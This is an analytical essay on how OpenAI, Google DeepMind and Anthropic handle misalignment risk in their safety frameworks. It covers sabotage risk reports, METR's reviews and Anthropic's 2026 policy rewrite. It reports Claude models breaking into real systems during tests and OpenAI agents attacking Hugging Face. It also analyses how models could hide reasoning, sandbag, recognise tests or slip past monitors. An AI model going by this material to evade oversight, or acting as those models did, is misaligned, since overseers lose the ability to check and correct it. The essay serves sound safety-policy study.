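These reasons don't fully excuse the delay, because a company can require protection against misalignment without measuring a model's tendencies. It can assume the model is hostile and test whether its safeguards would hold. OpenAI's 2025 framework suggests a test of this kind, in which red-teamers train a hostile agent, or play the part of one, and check whether the monitoring system catches it. Red-teamers were already testing misuse safeguards this way in 2023. The best argument in the companies' favour is that models at the time could do so little on their own that there was little to monitor.

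### Google DeepMind's stand-in for tendency

Google DeepMind set a level for the abilities a model would need to deceive its overseers. The latest wording, in Google's April 2026 framework, is based on instrumental reasoning, which means working out which steps would serve a goal. A model reaches the level when this reasoning gives it enough situational awareness and stealth that, without extra safeguards, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Situational awareness is the model's ability to discover and use relevant details of its own deployment, such as who is checking its work. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight.

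The argument behind the level goes like this:

1. To undermine its overseers on purpose, a model has to understand its situation and avoid getting caught.
2. If it can't do these things, its aims matter much less, and nobody needs to measure them.
3. Once it can, developers can no longer rely on its inability.
4. They should then act as if the model might be misaligned, and assess the risk or add safeguards.

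This approach is useful because reasoning is easier to test than intentions. It is also cautious, since a well-behaved model reaches the level just as a deceptive one would. But reaching the level is weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, because every sufficiently capable model will reach it. The test is unusually easy to undermine, because the models best at spotting tests and avoiding notice are also the most able to hide those skills. And a misaligned model could do damage without stealth if it had broad permissions and nobody was watching.

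When a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from high-risk uses inside the company. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This monitoring works only as long as that reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

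Tendency becomes relevant again at this stage. Google can accept the risk if it judges that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, or that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would cause significant harm. So Google uses ability to decide when to ask about misalignment, but it may answer the question with evidence about tendency, which is the hardest evidence to get. The unofficial analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judged the update an improvement overall but criticised Google's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism matters more for misalignment than for biology, where outsiders can at least check how well a filter works.

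The level also has less force than Google's Critical Capability Levels. It is one of the new Tracked Capability Levels, which Google uses for significant but not severe harm, and reaching it does not require a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Google requires a safety case only when a model speeds up or automates AI research enough to reach a Critical level. The April version put misalignment and AI research into one domain because Google reasoned that research ability is where misalignment risks could become severe.

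### Why only OpenAI's cyber category triggered protection

At the High level, OpenAI's 2025 framework required security controls and safeguards against misuse for biology and chemistry, but only security controls for self-improvement. Cybersecurity was the only one of the three tracked categories in which it also required safeguards against misalignment, and these applied to large-scale use inside the company.

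OpenAI chose cybersecurity because a model that can hack well and act on its own for long periods might break out of its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) or disable the software that monitors it. OpenAI would then lose its ability to track all other risks too. Hacking would be very useful to a misaligned model, so it makes sense as a trigger.

Hacking ability makes less sense as the only trigger for misalignment safeguards. The reviewer wanted internal use of models rated High in self-improvement to trigger them too. A model that works as a research engineer may not need to hack anything, because its job already gives it access to the company's code. OpenAI described this danger in its entry on undermining safeguards, which mentions models that plant vulnerabilities in the safeguards' code. It also described self-improvement as a source of "new challenges for human control", yet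 left misalignment safeguards out of the requirements for High in that category.

The reviewer qualified his criticism by noting that OpenAI listed a "misalignment" safeguards report as a possible response if a model had long-range autonomy and was also at High or Critical in any tracked category. Such a rule could cover biology and self-improvement too. But the report was only a possible response, and OpenAI set no threshold for long-range autonomy and did not promise to measure it before each release. Under the general procedure, staff should also consider both malicious users and misaligned models when they choose safeguards. OpenAI could therefore have protected against misalignment in all three categories, but it clearly committed to doing so in only one.

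He was also worried about what would count as protection. OpenAI offered five claims, any one of which might be enough if it covered the known routes to harm. He accepted one, that a model lacks the ability to act alone, and thought two others, strong oversight and restricted access, could work if OpenAI tested them properly. He was very concerned about the two claims about a model's tendencies, that it holds to human values and that it follows instructions. OpenAI suggested supporting these partly with red-teaming and with the record of earlier models, and he argued that neither can rule out a scheming model that misbehaves too rarely for testers to notice.

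### Did the delay hold back research?

Alignment research was under way at all three companies long before any framework required it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published work on training AI systems from human preferences, the basis of a method that later became standard for chatbots. By 2023, Anthropic had developed Constitutional AI, which trains a model against a written set of principles, and was studying the inner workings of models. In its first policy, Anthropic described Constitutional AI as complementary to the new commitments. Researchers did not need a capability level to justify this work, and the companies had commercial reasons to fund the training methods because they also made products more useful.

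OpenAI's 2023 sentence also suggests that an earlier requirement might have achieved little. From the start, it required the company to produce dependable evidence of alignment at the Critical level. But it specified no method, and models were too far from that level for the requirement to delay any release. Sixteen months later, OpenAI still had no agreed way to produce that evidence.

There is better evidence that the delay held back applied work, such as analysing how a particular model could cause harm inside a company and testing whether staff would catch it. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold that requires an affirmative case, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway, because it had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than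 Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had not made that commitment before the affirmative case became a requirement, even though alignment research already existed.

Anthropic might have written such reports even without the requirement once its models could do long tasks by themselves, and a sabotage report on a 2023 chatbot would have been short and not very informative. But the policy gave the work a definite purpose and set a point at which it had to be ready, as it had for the biology classifiers.

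The late start also left less time for misalignment research. Researchers had about twenty months between Anthropic's first promise of strong misuse safeguards and the release that needed them. For misalignment, they had less than eleven months between the firm requirement for an affirmative case and Anthropic's admission that it could hardly rule out the threshold, or about sixteen months counting from the requirement's first draft in October 2024. The people writing about misalignment also had to work out what would count as evidence.

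## The AI research level and the written case that a model is safe

Anthropic asked for that evidence at its levels for AI research, where a misaligned model could affect the code and data behind its successors. In March 2025 Anthropic split what had been a single threshold into two levels:

- AI R&D-4 covers a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic who works remotely.
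- AI R&D-5 covers a model that can cause a dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling, meaning the growth of effective compute.

The numbers of the AI R&D levels don't match those of the AI Safety Levels. For example, a model at AI R&D-4 needed ASL-3 security, and Anthropic also had to write the affirmative case.

The lower level concerns one job, while the upper level concerns the pace of progress. In 2026 Anthropic described a similar acceleration as two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, in a single year. If effective compute grew by a factor of *g* per year at that rate, a model would have to make it grow by *g*² in one year, so tenfold growth would have to become hundredfold growth.

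### A requirement without a specification

Researchers working on the affirmative case, unlike those working on the weapons filters, had only a description of the finished document. Nobody knew how much evidence would be enough or which experiments would produce it.

The word "affirmative" also raised the standard. To make an affirmative case, a company has to show that its tests found nothing alarming and argue that they would have found a problem if there were one. This means studying the tests as well as the model.

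Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases by breaking a broad claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly", into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. They have records of how often parts fail, and no part behaves better during an inspection in order to pass it. A misaligned model might. Since 2024 researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere had published sketches of safety cases for imagined future models. They mostly used three types of argument:

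- Inability: the model could not cause the harm even if it tried.
- Control: the safeguards would hold even if the model were hostile.
- Trustworthiness: the model has no tendency to cause the harm.

OpenAI's 2025 list of claims covers the same ground, and the company has since written guidelines for safety cases. A sketch of a safety case can assume that an experiment gave the right answer, but a company writing about a real model has to run the experiment.

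### A practice run on Claude Opus 4

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was Anthropic's first full attempt at a written case that a model is safe. Anthropic had not yet found any model to be at AI R&D-4, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues wrote the report "as practice" for duties the policy might impose later. Holden Karnofsky was one of the four main authors. METR and an internal Anthropic team that looks for holes in the company's alignment arguments reviewed the report.

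The report is about sabotage risk, the risk that a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The team listed nine ways this could happen. For example, a model might quietly underperform on safety research, plant weaknesses in code for a later model to use, or poison a successor's training data. It might also copy its weights out and run itself elsewhere, or skew decisions inside a government. For each route, the team listed the factors that made it less likely and estimated their strength.

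Three general claims supported the whole assessment:

1. Claude Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks that take more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On such tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when told to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two are inability arguments, and the third is about the model's tendencies. Anthropic (2025) expressed only moderate confidence that the model lacked consistent dangerous goals and the skill to carry out complex sabotage undetected. It concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

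### What METR found

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the most detailed outside criticism of this kind of argument. METR saw an unredacted version of the report and sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability or directly penalised it for writing down bad intentions in its chain of thought.

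The second assumption matters because a model that gets a lower score whenever it writes "I will cheat on this test" may learn to cheat without writing it down, rather than learn to stop cheating. Anthropic first replied that the amount of such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. The episode is good evidence that outside review is useful.

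METR agreed that the risk was low. It had raised six significant problems in an earlier draft of its review, and three were left in the final one:

- Claude Opus 4 might reason about misaligned goals without writing anything down. METR called this "instinctual" reasoning and thought that training could have instilled it. The claim that the model can't hide its reasoning on complex tasks does not rule this out, because keeping quiet about a goal may be a simple task.
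- The model might recognise a test without needing to reason about it, and behave well for that reason. Anthropic's argument relied heavily on tests of the model's behaviour, and METR thought the company overstated how far it could rule this out.
- Anthropic had not explained how it worked out how difficult some kinds of sabotage would be. Running a hidden copy of a model takes many steps, but poisoning training data might take few if the company took no precautions.

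METR also had doubts about evidence from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to test whether auditors notice. Auditors had caught them, but the planted behaviours were broad, common and easy to trigger. METR thought such results were weak evidence that anyone would catch a rare or subtle problem.

Another criticism concerned reward hacking, where a model finds a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic had trained against the hacks it caught, which also rewards a model for hiding them better. Anthropic responded that mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning had fallen at the same rate as hacks in its code. It argued that a model learning to hide its hacks would have stopped mentioning them sooner. METR didn't see why that had to be true, and considered this one of the most concrete ways Claude Opus 4 could be both misaligned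 and unexpectedly good at hiding it.

Despite these objections, METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Claude Opus 4 was not very capable. The model's limited ability therefore compensated for weak evidence about its tendencies, but would compensate less as models became more capable.

METR's independence also has limits. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic checked the review before publication but changed nothing. METR asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's checklist answers, to see whether their accounts matched, but had spoken to only one by the time it published.

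### From one report to a series

METR also recommended that Anthropic test its monitoring on model organisms and known real incidents, and measure whether a model can tell a test from real use, preferably after extra training to improve this ability. It asked for ways to establish an upper bound on the abilities of models that can work for tens or hundreds of hours, because evidence that models are unreliable on long tasks would no longer be available. It also suggested removing discussions of scheming from the training data, so that a model would have to work out such strategies for itself.

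In February 2026 Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and again rated the risk very low but not negligible. The report's threat model included honest mistakes in high-stakes work as well as the pursuit of dangerous goals. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the report, one from February and one from early March, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. In its February review, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

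The policy, rewritten that month, required such assessments regularly, as Risk Reports. The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, began with what people should expect of a model before testing it. Here the company considered its experience with earlier models, the incentives that training creates, and how hard researchers find it to deliberately produce a coherently or subtly misaligned model. The report then presented findings about the model's actual behaviour.

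METR (2026) reviewed a different part of the February report, on the danger of models automating AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the public report in that case too.

By April 2026 Anthropic had broken the ability to deceive overseers into parts that researchers could study separately. In an update on Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, it assessed opaque reasoning (thinking that doesn't appear in the written chain of thought), keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. It also considered whether the model might underperform on purpose, and described red-teaming of the system that monitors training. These questions are more precise than the pilot's claim about hidden reasoning, which METR had called too vague.

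### The argument of August 2026

The most elaborate version so far is Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), at 186 pages. It covers Anthropic's models as of 15 July, and its misalignment argument focuses on the two most capable, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal system, Model 2. Anthropic rated Model 2 slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 and had raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents.

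Anthropic sorts misalignment into kinds. Some is known, because staff have already seen it. The rest is unknown, and unknown misalignment can be pervasive, affecting the model's behaviour almost everywhere, or context-dependent, appearing only in certain situations. In simplified form, the expected harm from each kind is a product:

expected harm = *P* × *H* × *U*

Here *P* is the chance that the model has a given kind of misalignment, *H* is the harm it would cause if nobody stepped in, and *U* is the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. The total is low if, for every kind of misalignment, at least one factor is small enough. Anthropic describes the factors in words, without numbers.

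| Kind of misalignment | *P*, chance that it exists | *H*, harm if nobody steps in | *U*, share that safeguards miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since staff have seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | No claim that it is low | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low when multiplied by *H* | See previous column | Low |

The table depends on a claim about what the models can hide. Two other claims cover routes to catastrophe that Anthropic hasn't listed and misalignment that someone introduces deliberately, both of which the table leaves out.

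### Whether a model could hide its behaviour

Anthropic considers its models "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the methods it uses to check and restrain them. Most of the argument depends on this claim. Anthropic reasons that there probably isn't a problem because it has seen no sign of one, which assumes that a problem would have left signs.

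This is the claim Anthropic qualifies most heavily. Three of the four limitations it lists for the whole argument are that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow, and that models may notice tests more often than it believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised a test and changed their behaviour. Anthropic also conceded that the models might understand its monitoring better than its researchers think, and that its measures of test awareness were imperfect.

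Much else depends on this claim, which is stated only as "unlikely." It is also the claim that progress could most easily weaken, because planning, keeping track of details and anticipating what other people know are useful for both ordinary work and deception, and Anthropic can't easily train a model to be better at the first without making it better at the second.

### Known misalignment

Anthropic has seen its models misbehave but argues that the expected harm is low. It attributes the misbehaviour to models trying too hard to complete their tasks, and said it had seen no evidence that they were secretly pursuing anything else. It made an exception for sandbagging, which is inherently hard to detect. It also had not yet examined the records of an incident involving Mythos 5 during tests by the UK AI Security Institute.

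Events soon tested this claim. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) described four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them. It had disclosed three of the cases in July. Its first search of the records had missed some tests with internet access, so it found the fourth only in August, while gathering material for METR. A much wider search found no others as serious.

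The fourth case happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic rated that model's sabotage risk very low in February, it did not know that the model had already broken into a real system. The incident weakens any argument that relies on nobody having seen a problem, since the evidence went unnoticed in Anthropic's own records for about seven months. It doesn't show that the rating was wrong, because the model had been told the target was simulated.

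Whether such behaviour counts as misalignment is disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and later retreated from this. If the cause was a network setting, engineers can fix it and the risk falls. But if the models would also have gone ahead when the signs pointed to a real target, the expected harm from known misalignment is higher than Anthropic estimated.

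### Unknown and pervasive misalignment

The worst case is a model with bad aims that affect nearly everything it does and that nobody has noticed. Anthropic calls this "very unlikely" on the strength of four arguments, none of which it rates that highly on its own:

- Earlier Anthropic models, trained in similar ways, did not turn out like this, so it is unlikely.
- Researchers who deliberately train models to be pervasively misaligned get behaviour that is easy to spot, so it is somewhat unlikely.
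- The training that Mythos 5 and Model 2 went through is somewhat unlikely to have produced it, partly because signs would probably have appeared during training.
- Staff examined the models' behaviour and found no evidence of it, so it is unlikely.

Several moderate arguments that a model is safe can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose someone starts by thinking there is a one in five chance that the model is unsafe, or odds of 1 to 4, and each argument divides those odds by three. Four arguments divide them by 81. The odds are then 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3 percent.

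But at least two of these arguments, the one about earlier models and the one about observed behaviour, depend on the models being poor at hiding things. If the models are good at it, both arguments become much weaker. The other two then lower the odds only by a factor of 9, to a probability of about 2.7 percent, nine times the earlier figure. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a reader who doubts the claim about covert abilities should doubt this one too.

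In 2025, METR pointed out a separate weakness in the argument from deliberately misaligned models. Catching crude misbehaviour does not prove that auditors would catch the subtle kind. Anthropic became less confident in this argument after OpenAI's agents, while working on a cybersecurity test, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July.

### Misalignment that appears only in some situations

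A model might almost always behave well but go wrong in a rare combination of circumstances. Anthropic offers the same types of evidence against this possibility as against pervasive misalignment, but each is weaker because tests can easily miss rare behaviour.

Anthropic therefore also argues that a model would have to get many things right in a row to cause a catastrophe by one of the listed routes. It doesn't think current models are capable enough to do this within the limited situations that trigger the behaviour, so it calls the expected harm low. The fourth limitation it lists is that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and do more harm, than it expects.

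The argument from difficulty is reasonable for a plan with many steps, but it is weaker for a single harmful act by a model in a position of trust, such as approving a bad change to code that thousands of other systems use. Its strength also depends on how much responsibility the company gives its models, which managers decide and researchers can't settle with a test.

### Whether the safeguards would catch it

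Anthropic claims that safeguards are "likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from known and context-dependent misalignment. Its main argument is that a model that does something harmful inside the company will probably try more than once, many of those attempts will happen where they can be monitored, staff will probably detect at least one, and they will then probably prevent the harm.

Repeated attempts do much of the work. If monitoring catches each one independently with a chance *q*, the chance of catching at least one in *n* attempts is:

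1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each attempt has an illustrative 30 percent chance of being detected (*q*), ten independent attempts lead to at least one detection about 97 percent of the time. Fairly weak monitoring can therefore be enough against a model that keeps trying, but not against one that waits for a single good opportunity, or one whose attempts are not independent because they all fall into the same blind spot.

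Anthropic deals separately with harms that don't fit the chain. If a model copied its own weights to an outside computer, detecting it a week later would not undo the damage, so the safeguards have to stop the first attempt, which Anthropic thinks they are likely to do. It argues that slow, spread-out underperformance on safety research probably would not cause a catastrophe by itself and that staff might notice it. For use outside the company, Anthropic claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent harm, and it relies more on its view that customers use models less heavily and more cautiously than its own staff do.

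It also says only "somewhat likely" for unknown pervasive misalignment. The weaker wording is appropriate, because a model that has concealed bad aims from every earlier test has already gotten past some of the people and tools meant to catch it. Anthropic would have little protection it could be confident in if this happened, so nearly all of the reassurance about this case comes from the claim that it is very unlikely.

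### Whether the list of dangers is complete

The calculation covers eight routes to catastrophe, which are much the same as the pilot's nine without leaks that damage the developer. Anthropic claims that these are sufficient, mainly because they are the routes it found after thinking carefully about what could happen. That is hard to check. A longer list would be more reassuring only if somebody had tried to find another route and failed, and the July incidents suggest that there may be more to find. Anthropic defines the threat as a model misusing access that an organisation has given it, but in the cybersecurity tests the models broke into organisations that had given them no access.

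Anthropic also says there is a low risk that someone will deliberately make a model misaligned. It argues that hiding a capable backdoor from its checks would be difficult and that few people would have a reason to try. The argument about motive is weaker, because some governments would like a rival's most capable model to serve them secretly, and an employee with access to the training systems would be well placed to help. Anthropic removed such employees from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, so the difficulty of evading its checks matters more.

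Anthropic also included Claude's review of the risk assessment. Such a review can find gaps in the reasoning, but a model's opinion is poor evidence about whether models like it deceive people.

### Agreement about the risk, disagreement about the method

METR again sent Anthropic comments on the argument, but on stricter terms than METR wanted. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR still had less access than in 2025, when it could question staff and ask for more evidence. That access led to the correction about training pressure, which nobody could have found from the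 report alone. METR expected better terms in future because Anthropic has announced changes to how it works with independent evaluators.

Mowshowitz summed up METR's response to the August report as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low. Someone can hold both positions, accepting the conclusion because the models are still limited but doubting that the same argument would give the right answer for a more capable model. METR had taken that view of the pilot.

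In November METR published a second review with much greater access to private data, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's revised early-warning threshold. A company whose models have crossed a threshold owes certain safeguards and explanations even if the danger is small, so an outside check on the crossing matters as much as one on the risk.

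Mowshowitz had expected little of the Risk Reports but changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he credits Anthropic with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to, some of it alarming, though he notes that this assumes the company isn't leaving out the worst. A company that must make a case has to look into its own mistakes, and Anthropic then published many of the mistakes it found.

### The research that the case rewarded

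The pilot came about seven months after the firm requirement for an affirmative case, and more than three months before Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4. Going by that decision, Anthropic had a workable version of the case before it needed one. The exact lead time is unclear because nobody had defined a finished case and Anthropic called its own judgement about the threshold subjective.

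The policy clearly prompted the reports, since Bowman and colleagues say they were practising for it. It probably did less to prompt the research they drew on, because Anthropic was already auditing models before release and training misaligned ones for study. But the reports made some of this work more useful. Experiments on whether a model can reason without leaving a trace now affect the reports' main claim, and so do methods for measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Model organisms that misbehave subtly are more useful than ones that misbehave openly, because METR has said the open ones prove little. Careful records of training also became evidence, after a question about penalties on a model's reasoning led to a change in a published report.

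Most of this research is about finding problems in existing models. The written case relies less on methods of giving a model good aims, which serve mainly as a reason to expect the next model to resemble the last. It also barely covers who sets the direction of research. In 2025, METR complained that Anthropic focused on whether a model might spoil particular experiments and paid less attention to whether it might steer a safety team towards the wrong questions. A model could do that by giving plausible advice, without any single act that a monitor could catch.

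Research on models' inner workings plays a smaller part in the safety case than Dario Amodei expected in 2023. None of the eight claims of August 2026 is about those inner workings. Anthropic could do without such a claim as long as it could argue that its models were bad at hiding things. Once a model is good at hiding things, clean test results and monitors that raise no alarms will be much weaker evidence, and Anthropic will need another way to find out what the model is trying to do.

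## The unmet ASL-4 requirements and Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic had planned to handle models too capable for ASL-3 under two higher standards, ASL-4 and ASL-5, but it never finished writing either one. In February 2026, before it had judged any model capable enough to require them, it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to meet such standards unilaterally.

### What ASL-4 and ASL-5 were supposed to require

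In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained a model that reached ASL-3. It dropped this rule on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. In the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic explains that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so it would reconsider the whole list whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a fair objection to the numbering, but the change also removed the only deadline for defining ASL-4.

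Staff therefore worked from a shared impression of what the higher standards meant. Two capability levels were likely to require them: AI R&D-5, the dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and CBRN-4, which Anthropic added in March 2025 for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons. According to Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, people generally thought that once models reached either level, Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed attackers and perhaps also stop those attackers from jailbreaking its models.

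ASL-3 had been workable partly because its security standard excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Its classifiers could count as good enough because a skilled person needed about a week to find a universal jailbreak, but a government can employ many skilled people for many weeks and keep any jailbreaks they find secret.

AI R&D-5 also raised the problem of misalignment in very advanced systems. Karnofsky doubts that anyone could promise to solve it by a given date, because nobody knows how large the risk is, some of the dangers may not appear until models are much more capable, and much of the research is exploratory.

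In early 2026 Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability that its models would cross these thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the safeguards ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. For example, if the models crossed a threshold in two years and the safeguards took five, a company that followed its policy would have to stop for the three years in between.

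### Preparing for a standard nobody had described

Karnofsky says that work on ASL-4 lacked the urgency and focus of the ASL-3 work because its goals were daunting and abstract. As he saw it, the company could either pursue long-shot projects that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements would not apply soon, because governments imposed a pause on everyone or because models improved slowly.

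People can sometimes make progress on a vague goal. Nobody had specified the affirmative case for misalignment either, yet Anthropic wrote a practice version, took METR's criticism and tried again. But a rough draft of a written argument is already useful, while a partial defence against a determined state may not keep it out at all, and engineers can't easily tell how close they are to a full defence.

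Karnofsky also objects to how the levels affected Anthropic's judgement of its own models. If the company declared that a model had crossed CBRN-4 or AI R&D-5, its policy implied that it would have to pause or slow down alone. He expected this to damage the company badly and do the public little good. He felt strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track to be good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made an unreasonable call.

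He wanted the rewrite, so the claim that the old policy distorted people's judgement helps his case. The claim is also awkward for an Anthropic employee to publish, because readers can apply it to any earlier finding that a model was below a threshold. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below AI R&D-4, and admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Little depended on that judgement, since crossing the threshold would have required an affirmative case and Anthropic published a sabotage report anyway. An equally subjective judgement about AI R&D-5 could have decided whether the company kept training models.

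A stricter consequence gives people more reason to build the safeguard, but if they can't build it, it also gives them more reason to conclude that they don't need it yet.

### Karnofsky's three conditions

From this experience Karnofsky concluded that a forcing function works best when the goal is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A robustly beneficial goal is good for safety even after counting what else the same people could have done. Anthropic had instead based its old requirements on what would keep the risk low, whether or not anyone could meet them.

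The table applies his conditions to the examples he gives.

| Goal | Ambitious? | Achievable? | Robustly beneficial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong resistance to jailbreaks on weapons | Yes | Yes, as it turned out | He is unsure |
| ASL-3 security that also stops skilled insiders | Yes | Not in the time available | He doubts that weights were the best focus |
| ASL-3 security without skilled insiders | Not very | Yes | The same doubt |
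| Safeguards for CBRN-4 and AI R&D-5 | Yes | Not close | Not if it means pausing alone |

By his own account, none of these goals clearly meets all three conditions, including the classifiers, his best example of a policy driving research.

The classifiers also show how hard it is to judge in advance what is achievable. In 2024 Karnofsky still considered reliable refusal an open problem. If Anthropic had accepted only goals that its staff were confident of reaching, it might have left out reliable refusal. Karnofsky compares the new approach to a runner who goes faster when trying to beat a personal best than when trying to break the world record. But researchers working on an unsolved problem have nothing like a personal best to guide them.

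Anthropic also made the jailbreak goal easier while working toward it, by moving to a standard that allowed occasional breaches. The goal was achievable partly because Anthropic could relax the wording without losing the purpose. It had no obvious way to relax a standard for stopping hostile states from stealing model weights, because a state needs to steal them only once.

When a company chooses goals because they are achievable, reaching them shows that it did what it said, but not that its model is safe enough. That judgment also requires a definition of "safe enough", which the new policy gives separately.

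### What version 3.0 changed

Karnofsky thinks the old levels served three purposes at once: recommending what would make AI safe worldwide, organising public risk assessments, and pushing one company to finish its safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates them. The assessments now appear in Risk Reports. A Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals, is meant to push Anthropic to finish its safeguards. The recommendations appear in a table beside Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out regardless of what other companies do.

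| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams do not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Helping make novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; give governments policy proposals | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security near RAND's SL4 |
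| Models trusted enough to sabotage something important | Describe their abilities, tendencies and monitoring in Risk Reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
| Automating the research of large, expert teams | Security research, central logs of AI development, alignment assessments, externally reviewed Risk Reports | The same kind of argument for users backed by leading states, for insiders up to the chief executive, and for the models themselves |

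The second and fourth rows of the industry column come close to what staff had taken ASL-4 to mean. Anthropic still thinks roughly these safeguards are necessary, but it now recommends them instead of promising them.

The level of security it recommends also depends on politics. A company would have to defend its weights against the strongest plausible attackers that have not accepted credible safety rules, but parties that had accepted the rules would not need to guard against theft by each other. An agreement between governments could therefore make the standard easier to meet.

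The rewrite also has no separate threshold for nuclear and radiological weapons, which the old CBRN levels covered. For known types of weapon, the industry column lists only precautions against "opportunistic theft" of the weights. That is less than ASL-3 security, though Anthropic says it will maintain its own ASL-3 measures.

The main change concerns pausing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened by calling the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk "below acceptable levels". In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following its industry recommendations unilaterally. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen".

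When it announced the change, Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that compliance was easy. It rejected this option because easy requirements would have undermined the policy's purpose. Rejecting it was the more honest choice, since outsiders could easily have mistaken a weak ASL-4 standard for a strong one.

### What each company may do if its rivals are less careful

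Anthropic kept a few commitments to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will hold back development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the same level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If one competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

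The two commitments to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help design a new pathogen but could not do AI research on that scale would trigger neither commitment.

The commitments also don't cover the most likely situation, in which a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown. Anthropic concedes that it often won't know which situation it is in. Uncertainty led to more caution under the old policy, when Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached that level. Under the new policy, Anthropic has no duty to delay if it can't establish what its rivals are doing.

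Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, safeguards are compulsory by default, and OpenAI may lower them only after another developer has released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must announce the change and stay more protective than that developer. OpenAI therefore needs evidence to relax its requirements, while Anthropic needs evidence before its commitments to delay begin. But OpenAI can keep relaxing its safeguards as its least careful competitor does, provided it stays somewhat more protective.

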